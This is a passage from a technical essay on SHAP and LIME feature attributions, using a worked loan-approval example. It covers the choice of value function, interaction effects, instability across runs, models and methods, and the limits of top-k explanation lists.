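There are three common choices for v(S), which fill in the features that have not joined yet in different ways:

- **Independent filling** keeps the applicant's values for the features in S and draws the rest from the background data, whether or not they fit together. The literature also calls this the marginal or interventional value function.
- **Conditional filling** averages the model's output only over cases that share the applicant's values for the features in S. Other names for it are observational filling and the conditional expectation.
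- **Baseline filling** takes all the absent values from one chosen reference case.

The first two agree when the features are independent, as they are in the loan example. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much they can differ when the features are dependent. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and doesn't use x₂, but x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

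| Features known | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Contribution of x₁** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Contribution of x₂** | **0** | **0.25** |

The value functions differ only when x₂ alone is known. Independent filling draws x₁ at random, so x₂ makes no difference. Conditional filling uses only cases in which x₂ is 1, and x₁ is 1 in all of them. The output can then be predicted from x₂ alone, so x₂ gets half of the credit.

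Baseline filling replaces the average with a specific comparison. If the reference case is applicant P, R's contributions are −1 for income and 0 for the other two features, because a low income alone is enough to turn P's approval into a refusal. If the reference case is an approved applicant with a sufficient income, a clean record and a new account, the contributions are −0.833 for income, −0.333 for the record and +0.167 for the account. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend this approach, which they call Baseline Shapley. They proved a separate uniqueness theorem for it, with conditions that refer to the model itself and not just to v. They suggest choosing a baseline that shares the applicant's unchangeable characteristics, such as age, so that the whole difference is attributed to features the applicant can change. But there may be no obvious baseline to choose.

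### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling. Because the conditional averages are hard to estimate, they approximated them with independent filling, which Kernel SHAP uses. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether this approximation is a flaw that needs fixing.

Janzing and colleagues argue that setting each input directly, without adjusting the others to match, was the right choice. In their view, a list of contributions should show how each input affects the output, which requires changing that input while leaving the others alone. If the average covers only applicants with low incomes, their payment records also differ from those of applicants overall, so some of the effect of the payment record is counted as an effect of income. Setting the income directly avoids this. The argument requires no knowledge of how income and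 payment records affect each other in the world, because its only causal claim is that a program's inputs determine its output. They therefore warned other researchers against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional averages.

Conditional filling can also make a feature's contribution fall when a change in that feature raises the output. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model computes 100x + y, and the data contain three equally common cases: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When x is 1, raising y from 0 to 1 increases the output from 100 to 101, but y's contribution falls from about +16 to about −8. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so it indicates a high output. A reader who compared the contributions for the two cases would conclude that raising y lowers the output.

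Sparse data also cause a problem. If an applicant shares no feature value with anyone else in the data, knowing any one value is enough to identify the applicant and the prediction. SHAP then gives every feature an equal share, regardless of how the model uses it. Averaging over applicants with similar values instead of identical ones can avoid this, but the contributions then depend on how similar the values have to be.

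The case for conditional filling depends on what v(S) should mean. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that it should be the best guess at the prediction given only the features in S. If an applicant's income is known to be low, a good guess reflects the fact that missed payments are more common among people with low incomes. Independent filling ignores this information and averages over combinations that may rarely occur. Aas and colleagues extended Kernel SHAP to draw the absent values from an estimate of their conditional distribution. When only a few features are known, the method can use similar cases in the training data. When more are known, there are too few similar cases, and assuming a standard statistical distribution works better.

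They tested this on simulated data for which they could calculate the conditional Shapley values. With a linear model and three normally distributed features, the original Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but every alternative did better once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. Few real tables have columns so weakly correlated. However, the experiment counts any distance from the conditional values as an error. It shows that the two definitions diverge even at low correlations, and someone who agrees with Janzing and colleagues would conclude that the alternatives gave the wrong contributions.

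Independent filling has its own serious weakness because it runs the model on impossible cases. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the first two. If the explainer keeps the first two and draws the third at random, nearly every composite breaks this rule. Training did not prepare the model to handle such inputs sensibly, but its outputs for them still affect the explanation. This dependence on unrealistic inputs also lets someone build a discriminatory model whose explanations look harmless.

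Kumar and colleagues call the choice between independent and conditional filling a catch-22 because they see problems with both. One of their objections to conditional filling is that adding a redundant column changes the contributions. In the loan example, suppose the bank's data include a second column that repeats the income condition, and the model ignores it. With independent filling, the new column gets 0 and the other numbers stay the same. With conditional filling, the two income columns get −0.198 each, the missed payment goes from −0.042 to −0.031, and the long account drops from +0.083 to +0.052. Even the features unrelated to income get new contributions, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

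Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. They recommend independent filling for someone who has been refused a loan, because the applicant wants to know about the bank's model. They trained a model on Lending Club data to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by both methods, and then set up to ten features to their average values in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the ranking from independent filling.

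The test favours independent filling almost by design. The model was linear on the scale being measured, so a feature's contribution under independent filling is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. Still, the result confirms that conditional filling can direct an applicant to features that have little effect on the score.

Their second case is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. Here the model is only a means to study the biology. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a group of related ones and ignore the rest. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 genes because it shared the credit with related genes that the model had left out. But independent filling gave a similar benefit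 when the researchers instead trained an elastic net, which spreads its weights over related genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the calculations for conditional filling took six hours.

Conditional filling can also help an auditor look for proxies. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from four features, including waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). Conditional filling still gave BMI a contribution because BMI is related to the features the model uses. Similarly, it could reveal that a lending model draws on information about a protected characteristic that the bank has removed from the table. The auditor would have to treat the contribution as evidence of a statistical link, because the list of contributions could wrongly suggest that the model uses the characteristic directly.

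For questions about what a particular model does with an application, Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument, and the conditional list for the copied feature is misleading. The problem of impossible composites remains and is worst when features are closely related. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which accounts for the fact that changing one feature may change another. If a higher income makes missed payments less likely, this method attributes to income both its direct effect on the score and its indirect effect through the payment record, and it can report the two separately. It requires some knowledge of what causes what.

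Sarpong and Commey point out that TreeSHAP offers both independent filling and a version that estimates conditional averages from the number of training cases in each branch of the trees. Knowing that a list came from TreeSHAP may therefore not be enough to tell what it measures. When a tree model has correlated features, its SHAP list is hard to interpret without knowing which option the analyst chose.

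### What the sum hides

Even with an agreed value function, reducing a model's behaviour to one amount per feature loses information about how the features work together. An example from Lundberg and Lee shows this, although they presented it in support of SHAP. In the example, a sickness score is 0 for a person with no symptoms, 5 for a person with only a fever or only a cough, and 2 for a person with both.

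For someone with both symptoms, the Shapley calculation averages each symptom's effect over the two orders in which the symptoms can be added. If the fever is added first, it raises the score by 5, and the cough then lowers it by 3. If the cough is added first, it raises the score by 5, and the fever then lowers it by 3. Each symptom therefore gets (5 − 3)/2, or +1, and together they account for the score of 2.

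Neither symptom ever changes the score by 1 in this model. Each +1 is the average of +5 and −3, and the list doesn't show that it combines two large effects in opposite directions. Curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5, though a reader could easily take the two +1s for small, separate problems and expect the score to fall to 1.

Lundberg and Lee told the story to 30 people on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the score of 2 between the symptoms. The most common answer agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. In a second test, 52 people divided a profit of $5 among three men who were paid according to the best individual result in a quiz. SHAP again came closest to the most common answer. This suggests that many people find the Shapley division fair when they already know the rules that produce the total. A reader of an explanation has to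 work out those rules from the contributions, but the participants did not. Lundberg and Lee also did not ask them what would happen if the cough went away.

The same loss of information occurs in the loan example. The long account gets +0.083 for both applicant R and applicant P, although P could close it safely and R would need it if the income rose.

Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme case, a model that multiplies its inputs together. If the inputs are independent and average 0, each gets an equal share of the output, however large or small the input is. With inputs of 10 and 0.2, the output is 2 and both get +1. The expected output stays at 0 until the last input is revealed, so that input gets all the credit, and each input is last equally often. They conclude that Shapley values suit models that add up separate effects and are much less informative about other models.

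One reply is to list interactions separately. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, extends the Shapley value from single features to groups. For the sickness score, it gives +5 to the fever, +5 to the cough and −8 to the combination, which add up to 2. A reader can see that the symptoms partly cancel each other out. The ordinary Shapley value splits the −8 between the symptoms, subtracting 4 from each, which leaves each at +1.

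For applicant R, the version of the index that covers pairs gives six numbers:

| Feature or pair | Amount |
|---|---|
| Low income | −0.375 |
| Missed payment | −0.125 |
| Long account | +0.125 |
| Low income with missed payment | +0.083 |
| Low income with long account | −0.167 |
| Missed payment with long account | +0.083 |

The fifth row contains the information that was missing from the original list. By itself the long account improves R's prospects, but the low income more than cancels this. Adding the pairs makes the explanation longer and harder to understand. The positive amount for a low income with a missed payment corrects for double counting, since a missed payment makes no further difference to an applicant whose income is already too low for the loan. It does not mean that the combination is good for R. The number of entries also grows quickly, and a model with 20 features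 has 190 pairs in addition to the 20 single contributions. Groups of three or more features would need further entries, unless the index divides their effects among the pairs, as it does here.

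## Why the lists change from run to run and from model to model

A bank can explain the same refusal twice and get two different lists. Some differences are estimation errors caused by too small a random sample. Others remain however large the sample is, because the two lists describe different models or were computed to answer different questions.

### The same model and the same applicant

LIME, Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling all rely on random samples, so another run can produce a different list for the same model and applicant. With 10 random orders in permutation sampling, applicant R's low income always has the largest contribution. The long account should rank second, at +0.083, and the missed payment third, at −0.042. But in about 6 percent of runs the missed payment ranks above the long account, and in another 6 percent the two tie. With 100 orders, the ranking is almost always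 right.

Models with more features can produce much larger changes. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Kernel SHAP five times on the same trained models and the same cases, drawing a new random sample of 100 background rows each time. In one case, a neural network gave an applicant from a German credit dataset a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the three largest contributions came from credit amount, existing credits and loan length. In another, they came from savings, checking account and credit history. Over the five runs, existing credits ranked from second to eleventh out of 16 features, and no feature was in the top three more than three times.

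This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

To compare the top of two lists, Hwang and colleagues used the top-k Jaccard distance. It takes the k features with the largest contributions in each list, ignoring signs, and equals

1 − (number of features in both sets) / (number of features in either set).

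Two top-three lists that share two features contain four different features in total, so the distance between them is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. The distance is 0.8 if they share one feature and 1 if they share none, as in the two runs for the German applicant. The order of the features within each list does not affect the distance.

They also measured how far the numbers moved, using the Euclidean distance between two lists. By this measure the runs looked stable, since almost no two runs for the same case differed by more than a benchmark calculated from randomly generated lists. Yet on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top three features differed in 49 percent of the comparisons between runs of the same neural network.

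Both results can be true because many contributions are nearly equal. The German applicant's four largest features had median contributions between 0.038 and 0.055, while the credit amount's contribution varied from 0.018 to 0.088. A change of a few hundredths is small compared with a probability of 0.94, but it is enough to reorder the list. Reporting only the average change in the numbers hides this reordering.

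The top-ranked feature can also change between runs. For each case, Hwang and colleagues identified the feature with the largest average contribution over the five runs. On the German data and a diabetes dataset, that feature came first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, it came first in only 70 percent, and for about two-thirds of the borrowers the top feature was not the same in all five runs. For several types of model on this dataset, the rankings varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

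Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, so Kernel SHAP could evaluate all 1,024 subsets. The instability there must therefore come from the background data, because each sample of 100 borrowers is a slightly different comparison group.

LIME's results vary between runs because it generates new altered copies each time. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a random forest's predictions for 120 people in American census data, using 5,000 copies per explanation. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Patel attributes the SHAP variation to the sampling of feature subsets, so the SHAP figure probably doesn't reflect the changes in background data that caused the problems on Give Me Some Credit.

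### Similar applicants and recoded features

In 2018 David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. According to Patel, they proposed ways to measure this and found that common methods scored poorly.

However, a list sometimes has to change abruptly because the model's output does. In the loan example, the model refuses an applicant with a missed payment and a long account at an income of 39,900 and approves the same applicant at 40,100. The SHAP contribution of the long account jumps from +0.083 to +0.292. The jump is correct because the long account makes up for the missed payment only once the income is sufficient.

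LIME's list can also jump when the model treats two applicants alike. Suppose the bank raises the income threshold to 42,000, while one of LIME's bins still ends at 40,000. The model now refuses both applicants because their incomes are too low, but those incomes fall into different bins. LIME with a wide kernel compares the average score in each bin with the overall average. If most people in the higher bin earn more than 42,000, LIME counts the first applicant's income against approval and the second's in favour of it. A measure of the distance between lists cannot distinguish this fault from the correct jump in the SHAP list.

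Whoever prepares the data also decides what counts as a feature. The bank could merge the payment record and the age of the account into one column, "acceptable track record", which equals 1 if either condition holds. Every applicant would get the same decision as before, but R's SHAP list would change. The low income's contribution would go from −0.417 to −0.438, and the track record would contribute +0.063. R's income and its effect on the decision would stay the same, but its contribution would change because merging two features changes the orders in which features can join.

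Patel tested a milder kind of recoding on the random forest, which predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel kept the forest fixed but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bin. With three bins of equal width, everyone under about 41 counted as 29. The SHAP contribution of age then moved by a median of 0.0215, or about two percentage points of probability, which was 59 times the usual movement between reruns. In the mildest of the six versions, the movement was still 2.4 times the usual movement between reruns.

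The rankings barely changed. In every version, the median rank correlation with the original list was at least 0.979, and the top three features were typically the same. But someone who compares the sizes of the contributions could still reach a different view of how much age mattered. Hwang and colleagues found the reverse, so stability in either the ranking or the contribution sizes doesn't guarantee stability in the other.

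Part of the change in the age contribution is correct. Patel showed that, for Kernel SHAP, binning the ages is exactly equivalent to explaining the original forest's prediction for a person with a rounded age, compared with background people whose ages are also rounded. A 40-year-old whom the model treats as 29 should therefore get a different contribution for age. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 percent of the people, so checking only the predictions would not have revealed how much the explanations changed. LIME's age weight changed by more than it varies between reruns in only two of the six versions, partly because that variation is so large.

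### Retrained models

Suppose the bank's data record the income condition twice, once from payslips and once from tax returns, and the two columns always agree. One model uses only the payslip column and another uses only the tax-return column. They make the same decision for every applicant, so they are equally accurate. With independent filling, SHAP gives R's payslip income −0.417 and tax-return income 0 under the first model, and the reverse under the second.

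The lists rank the two identical columns in opposite orders, and both are exactly right, so more sampling would not make them agree. Conditional filling would, but only by giving the two columns equal contributions.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this kind of example into a theorem. It concerns global rankings, which order features by their importance to a model as a whole, usually measured by the average size of their SHAP contributions over many cases. They define three properties:

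- A ranking is **faithful** to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is **stable** if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is **complete** if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives more importance to the first and another that gives more importance to the second. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties.

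Suppose a ranking of the two features, A and B, has all three properties. Because it is complete, it must put one of them first, say A. Because it is stable, it also puts A first for the model that gives more importance to B, so it is not faithful to that model, which contradicts the supposition. If the ranking puts B first, the same argument applies to the other model.

The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem, so the logic is sound, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that two models rank the features in opposite orders. A single fixed ranking cannot match both. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how often retraining produces such models. Caraker and colleagues argue that this is inevitable if the correlated features are interchangeable and the training is random and favours neither. Each feature should then rank higher in half of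 the models.

Few real features are perfectly interchangeable. Two features swap places often only if they are strongly correlated and similarly important. In a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48 percent, close to a coin toss. Another pair in the same data had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2 percent, because one feature clearly mattered more. On real loan data from Lending Club, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, yet none of them was unstable. The training also has to vary. When the researchers turned off random subsampling in XGBoost, a program that builds models from decision trees, 50 runs on the same data gave identical rankings.

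To find out how common the problem is, they trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68 percent), at least one pair of correlated features had a flip rate above 10 percent, meaning that at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest about the pair's order. One such pair is enough to count a dataset as unstable, and datasets with more features contain many more pairs. This helps explain why the share of unstable datasets was 35 percent among those with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent among larger ones.

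Caraker and colleagues call 68 percent a lower bound because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair whose true flip rate is just above 10 percent. However, a pair with a true rate of 8 percent would also appear to exceed 10 percent by chance about one time in five. A dataset with hundreds of pairs could produce many such false positives, so the true share might be higher or lower than 68 percent.

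The theorem does not directly cover the explanation of a single refusal, but the same argument applies whenever two models rank one applicant's features in opposite orders. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, 25 models assessed 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the leading reason depended on the model. An American lender could therefore disclose a different reason after retraining its model, even if its data and lending policy had not changed.

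How much the lists change also depends on the type of model. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, used records of 5,964 shipments of medicines and test kits to predict whether each went by air rather than by land or sea. They trained each of six models 20 times on different random splits of the data and compared SHAP's top five features across each model's runs. The average overlap (1 minus the Jaccard distance) was 0.80 for a gradient-boosting model, 0.76 for a random forest and 0.38 for a small neural network. Two top-five lists have an overlap of 0.67 if they share four features and 0.43 if they share three.

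The average overlap between different types of model was only 0.44, and one pair had a single feature in common. Their accuracies differed by less than four percentage points. The correlations between the full rankings were much higher, from 0.83 to 0.98, because most of the 47 features hardly mattered in any of the models. A high correlation over a long list can hide disagreement about the few features people will read.

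Balfaqih and Arief also checked whether the lists identified features that the models used. Replacing SHAP's top five features with their average values changed the predicted probability by an average of 18.3 percentage points, and replacing LIME's top five changed it by 16.3 points, compared with 4.7 for five random features. The lists therefore described their own models reasonably well, and much of the disagreement between the lists reflected real differences in how the models worked.

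Two studies have tried to separate such differences from sampling noise. For neural networks trained on the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that rerunning Kernel SHAP on one network made 11 percent of feature pairs unstable, while retraining the network made 87 percent unstable. Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining usually caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer on their two small datasets. Rerunning caused more on their two large ones, plausibly because more training data leaves less room for the models to differ. The studies also measured different things. Caraker and colleagues averaged contributions over many cases, which cancels some of the sampling noise that affects a single applicant's list.

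### Different methods

Two methods can also disagree about the same prediction by the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable, so they instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. They also checked whether the methods ranked two features of particular interest, such as salary and credit score, in the same order.

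The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Two lists for applicant R show how they work. LIME, with a weight of 1/4 per change, gives −0.84 for the low income, +0.16 for the long account and −0.04 for the missed payment. SHAP, with an approved applicant who has a new account as its reference case, gives −0.833 for the low income, −0.333 for the missed payment and +0.167 for the long account. Four of the measures give the share of the top k features that match:

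| Measure | What counts as a match | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The feature is in both lists | 1/2 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | It also has the same rank | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | It is in both lists with the same sign | 1/2 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | It has the same rank and sign | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The other two measures compare the order of any features the user selects. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both lists, which is 2/3 for R's three features. The last measure, rank correlation, is 0.5 here.

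Feature agreement is 1 for the top three because the model has only three features. Krishna and colleagues' experiment on a model that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants has a milder version of this problem, because it compared the top five of only seven features. Two random top-five lists would share 71 percent of their features on average, so fairly high feature agreement is weak evidence that two methods agree. The rankings came from LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that use a neural network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. Rank correlations are more informative here, and for 14 of the 15 pairs of methods they were negative for some defendants.

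Disagreement was stronger for a neural network that sorted news articles by topic. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. But when LIME and Kernel SHAP explained an image classifier using the same patches of each photograph, they shared 95 percent of their top features. The researchers ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than usual, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. The methods also define a contribution differently, and how much this matters depends on the model and on the features that make up the explanation.

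In the freight study, SHAP gave the quantity of goods in one air shipment to Nigeria a positive contribution under most of the models, while LIME gave it a negative weight. Balfaqih and Arief explain that their version of LIME measures a slope, or how the prediction would change if the quantity rose slightly, whereas SHAP compares the actual quantity with the background data. The same thing happens in the linear model of income from the previous section. The slope is positive for everyone because higher income favours approval, but an applicant who earns less than average has a negative SHAP contribution.

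Practitioners have no agreed way to handle such conflicts. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of whom had also been interviewed, pairs of explanations chosen because they disagreed strongly. When a disagreement involved Kernel SHAP, participants chose it 67 percent of the time. Participants often preferred a method because of its theory or publication date, because it matched their intuition, or because it was commonly used with tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide.

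The numbers are small, but the reliance on intuition is worrying. The paper that introduced LIME showed that a list can expose a bad model by highlighting something irrelevant, like the snow behind a wolf. A data scientist who always keeps the more sensible-looking of two lists could discard the one that shows the model is faulty.

### Remedies and their costs

Drawing more samples is the most direct way to reduce estimation error, but it can be slow. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) used Kernel SHAP to explain how a language model classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. With 200 samples per review, each explanation took 3.5 seconds, but two runs shared only about one of their top five words and had a rank correlation of 0.16. With 8,000 samples, the runs shared 3.7 of the top five words and the correlation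 rose to 0.63, but each explanation took 123 seconds.

Yang and colleagues then trained a second model to predict the contributions directly. It took less than 0.05 seconds per review and gave the same list every time. But training it first requires slow, careful explanations of several thousand examples for each classifier. The second model's predictions can also be wrong, and repeating them won't reveal the error.

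Statistical tests can show when the sample is large enough to rank the features reliably. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) uses the estimated contributions and their sampling errors to test whether the largest contribution really exceeds the others. If it passes, the method tests the second against those below it, and so on until a test fails. The ranks that pass are all correct with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. A related test verifies which features are in the top K, but not their order.

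The same tests can control the sampling, so that the explainer keeps drawing samples until the top K pass. An ordinary test repeated often enough will eventually give a significant result by luck, so Goldwasser and Hooker adapted a test designed for repeated use. Halving the gap between two features' contributions roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to separate them, and if the contributions are equal, no number of samples is enough.

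Stabilised LIME (S-LIME, not the s-LIME of Gaudel et al.) applies a similar idea to the features that LIME selects. It keeps generating altered copies until a test indicates that another run would probably select the same features. In 2021, Slack and colleagues proposed Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP, which instead attach an interval to each number to show its uncertainty. This gives the reader more numbers to interpret, and Hwang and colleagues point out that the evaluation of this method did not address changes in rank.

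A certified list can still be misleading if LIME's kernel width is unsuitable or the background data lack the right comparison group. The tests show only that the ranking matches the one the same method would reach with unlimited sampling.

A larger or better-chosen background sample can also reduce the noise. On Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues increased the sample from 100 rows to 1,600, and the share of comparisons with different top-three features fell from 49 to 19 percent. This takes about 16 times as many runs of the model. Choosing 100 rows that closely match the full dataset takes less computation but is less effective. One such method, Compress Then Explain, reduced the share of comparisons with different leading features from 43 to 32 percent.

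Replacing the data with 100 cluster averages nearly eliminated the variation, but it also changed the lists. For a decision tree, 89 percent of the top-three lists produced this way differed from the list based on all the training data, compared with 6 percent of those produced from ordinary random samples. An analyst who considered only stability would therefore choose the method whose lists usually differed from the full calculation.

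Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the range of each contribution and how often each feature reaches the top three. For the German applicant, such a report would show that no feature is reliably in the top three. Five runs take five times as much computing time as one, and a single run over the 9,000 test cases from Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

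None of this helps when retrained models actually use different features. Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH, which averages the importance of each feature over about 25 separately trained models. They then test whether the average difference in importance between two correlated features is large compared with its variation from model to model. If it isn't, they report a tie and describe the two features as interchangeable, which gives up completeness in return for stability.

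The number of models needed depends on the pair. To keep the chance of a wrong order below 5 percent, it is about

2.71 × σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference in average importance and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between individual models. For the perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, Δ is only about 0.15 times σ, so the formula gives about 120 models. With 25, the pair still had a flip rate of 30 percent. The researchers report a rate of zero with 50, but they had trained only 50 models in total, so this probably means that they were comparing the same average with itself.

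Averaging requires extra training, and it also changes what the ranking describes. An averaged ranking suits a researcher who wants to know which features generally help to predict default. But the bank decides with one model, and an average over 25 models can include features that this model ignores. If the bank's model uses only payslip income, a ranking that ties payslips with tax returns gives the wrong explanation for R's refusal, even though it summarizes the data fairly. For questions about a particular model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's SHAP values with a warning that the order may change after retraining.

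## What is lost when the list is cut to a few features

A full contribution list has one entry for every feature the model uses. The freight models had 47 features, a lender's model may use hundreds, and a text can contain thousands of words. Few people would read a list that long, so analysts usually show only the k largest contributions, called a top-k list. This shorter list can leave most of the prediction unexplained even if every number in it is correct.

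### How much a reader can keep in mind

Designers often justify short lists by citing research on working memory, which holds information while a person is using it. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), George Miller noted that people can repeat back about seven digits, letters or words after one hearing. Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) and put the limit at three to five items when people cannot rehearse or group them.

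A designer can't use these figures to decide how many features to show. The experiments tested memory for unrelated items that people could no longer see, whereas an applicant can reread a letter. Readers also differ in what they treat as one item. Miller described a colleague who learned to translate strings of ones and zeros into larger units and could then repeat about 40 of them. Similarly, a loan officer might read five entries about borrowing as one fact, "too much debt", while an applicant reads them as five.

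In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested a task closer to reading an explanation. Participants interpreted graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others. They did worse with four variables than with three, and no better than chance with five. This limit applies to understanding how features work together, as in the loan model's "or". It matters less for a contribution list, where the reader only has to compare separate amounts, so a list of ten may be tedious but is still manageable.

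### Cutting before and after the calculation

LIME selects K features, originally with K-Lasso, and then calculates their final weights. SHAP normally calculates a contribution for every feature, and someone shortens the list afterwards for a chart or a letter. Shortening the list therefore doesn't change the SHAP values that remain, but a feature's LIME weight can depend on K.

When LIME's list is cut to a few words, the contribution shown for one word can include part of the effect of a word that was dropped. Suppose two words in a long review each raise a classifier's score by 0.3, and no other word matters. LIME makes copies of the review with words removed and picks at random how many words each copy keeps, so a copy that contains one of the two words is more likely to contain the other. With a flat kernel, which weights all copies equally, the second word is present in two-thirds of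 the copies that contain the first and in one-third of those that don't. If the list is cut to one word (K = 1), LIME credits that word with its own 0.3 plus a third of the other word's 0.3, for a total of 0.4.

For tabular data, LIME samples each column independently, so with enough perturbed copies, shortening the list hardly changes the remaining weights but makes the surrogate less accurate. For applicant R, whom the loan model refuses, LIME with a flat kernel gives low income a weight of −0.75 whether the list has three entries or one. But the surrogate reproduces 0.73 of the variation with three entries and only 0.60 with income alone.

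### A list that accounts for a third of the gap

Suppose a larger lending model has 20 features and an average score of 0.70. One applicant scores 0.30, which is 0.40 below average, and SHAP divides the difference as follows.

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Card debt | −0.12 |
| Recent late payment | −0.10 |
| Long tenancy | +0.08 |
| **Sum of the top three** | **−0.14** |
| 17 other features | −0.26 |
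| **Total** | **−0.40** |

The top three features account for 0.14 of the 0.40, or 35 percent. The other 17 together lowered the score by more than twice as much as card debt did, though they average only about −0.015 each and none comes near the top three. An applicant who received only the first three rows would have no reason to suspect that so much was missing, because the entries are plausible and one is even favourable.

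A long tail of small contributions can arise when many columns in a table measure the same thing. If a dozen columns record slightly different aspects of a person's borrowing, the model may use a little of each. Borrowing could then be the main reason for a low score even though no single column ranks high.

A somewhat longer list would not help much. If the 17 small contributions were equal, the list would need to include 18 of the 20 features for the omitted contributions to total less than a tenth of the gap.

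The remedy is to add the combined contribution of the other features and the total, as in "17 other features: −0.26; total: −0.40". This takes no further runs of the model, because the remainder is the applicant's difference from the average minus the sum of the listed contributions. The waterfall chart in the SHAP software already has a row for the features it doesn't show individually, but that row is lost if an employee copies only the top three names into a letter. LIME's weights have no such total, so a short LIME list needs the surrogate's fit and its prediction for the applicant instead.

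Even the remainder can hide large effects that cancel out. The −0.26 could consist of 17 small negative contributions, or of ten features at −0.05 each and seven that together add 0.24. By absolute size, the top three features make up 54 percent of all contributions in the first case and 29 percent in the second. Reporting the negative and positive sums separately would distinguish the two cases, because the second would appear as −0.50 and +0.24.

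The applicant still wouldn't know which features are in the remainder. If the bank has recorded one of those 17 values wrongly, the applicant can't spot the mistake from a sum, so the full list should also be available to anyone who wants to check the data.

### The largest contributions may not decide the outcome

Suppose the bank approves scores of 0.55 or more and the model is linear, so moving a feature to its average removes exactly its contribution. Card debt and late payments lower the applicant's score the most, but bringing both to the average would raise it only from 0.30 to 0.52, and the bank would still refuse.

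The top three contributions alone are not enough to produce the refusal, either. Another applicant with the same card debt, late payment and tenancy, but average values for everything else, would score 0.70 − 0.14 = 0.56, and the bank would approve that application. The refusal depends on the small contributions that the list leaves out.

This problem also occurs in the three-feature loan model, even when no features are cut from the list. Applicant P meets all three conditions, and the sufficient income has by far the largest contribution, +0.458. But a sufficient income doesn't guarantee approval, because an applicant with a missed payment and a new account would still be refused. For someone who meets none of the conditions, the SHAP contributions are −0.208 for the low income and −0.083 for each of the others. The low income guarantees refusal, but a higher income alone would not lead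 to approval. The size of a contribution doesn't show whether a feature guarantees the decision or whether changing it alone would reverse the decision, because the contribution is an average over many combinations of known and unknown features, and each of these questions concerns particular combinations.

### Shorter lists that keep the tail

One way to shorten a list is to group related features and report one amount per group. The 20 features might fall into four groups:

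| Group | Features | In the top three | Rest of the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 6 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.19 |
| Payment history | 5 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Income and work | 5 | none | −0.09 | −0.09 |
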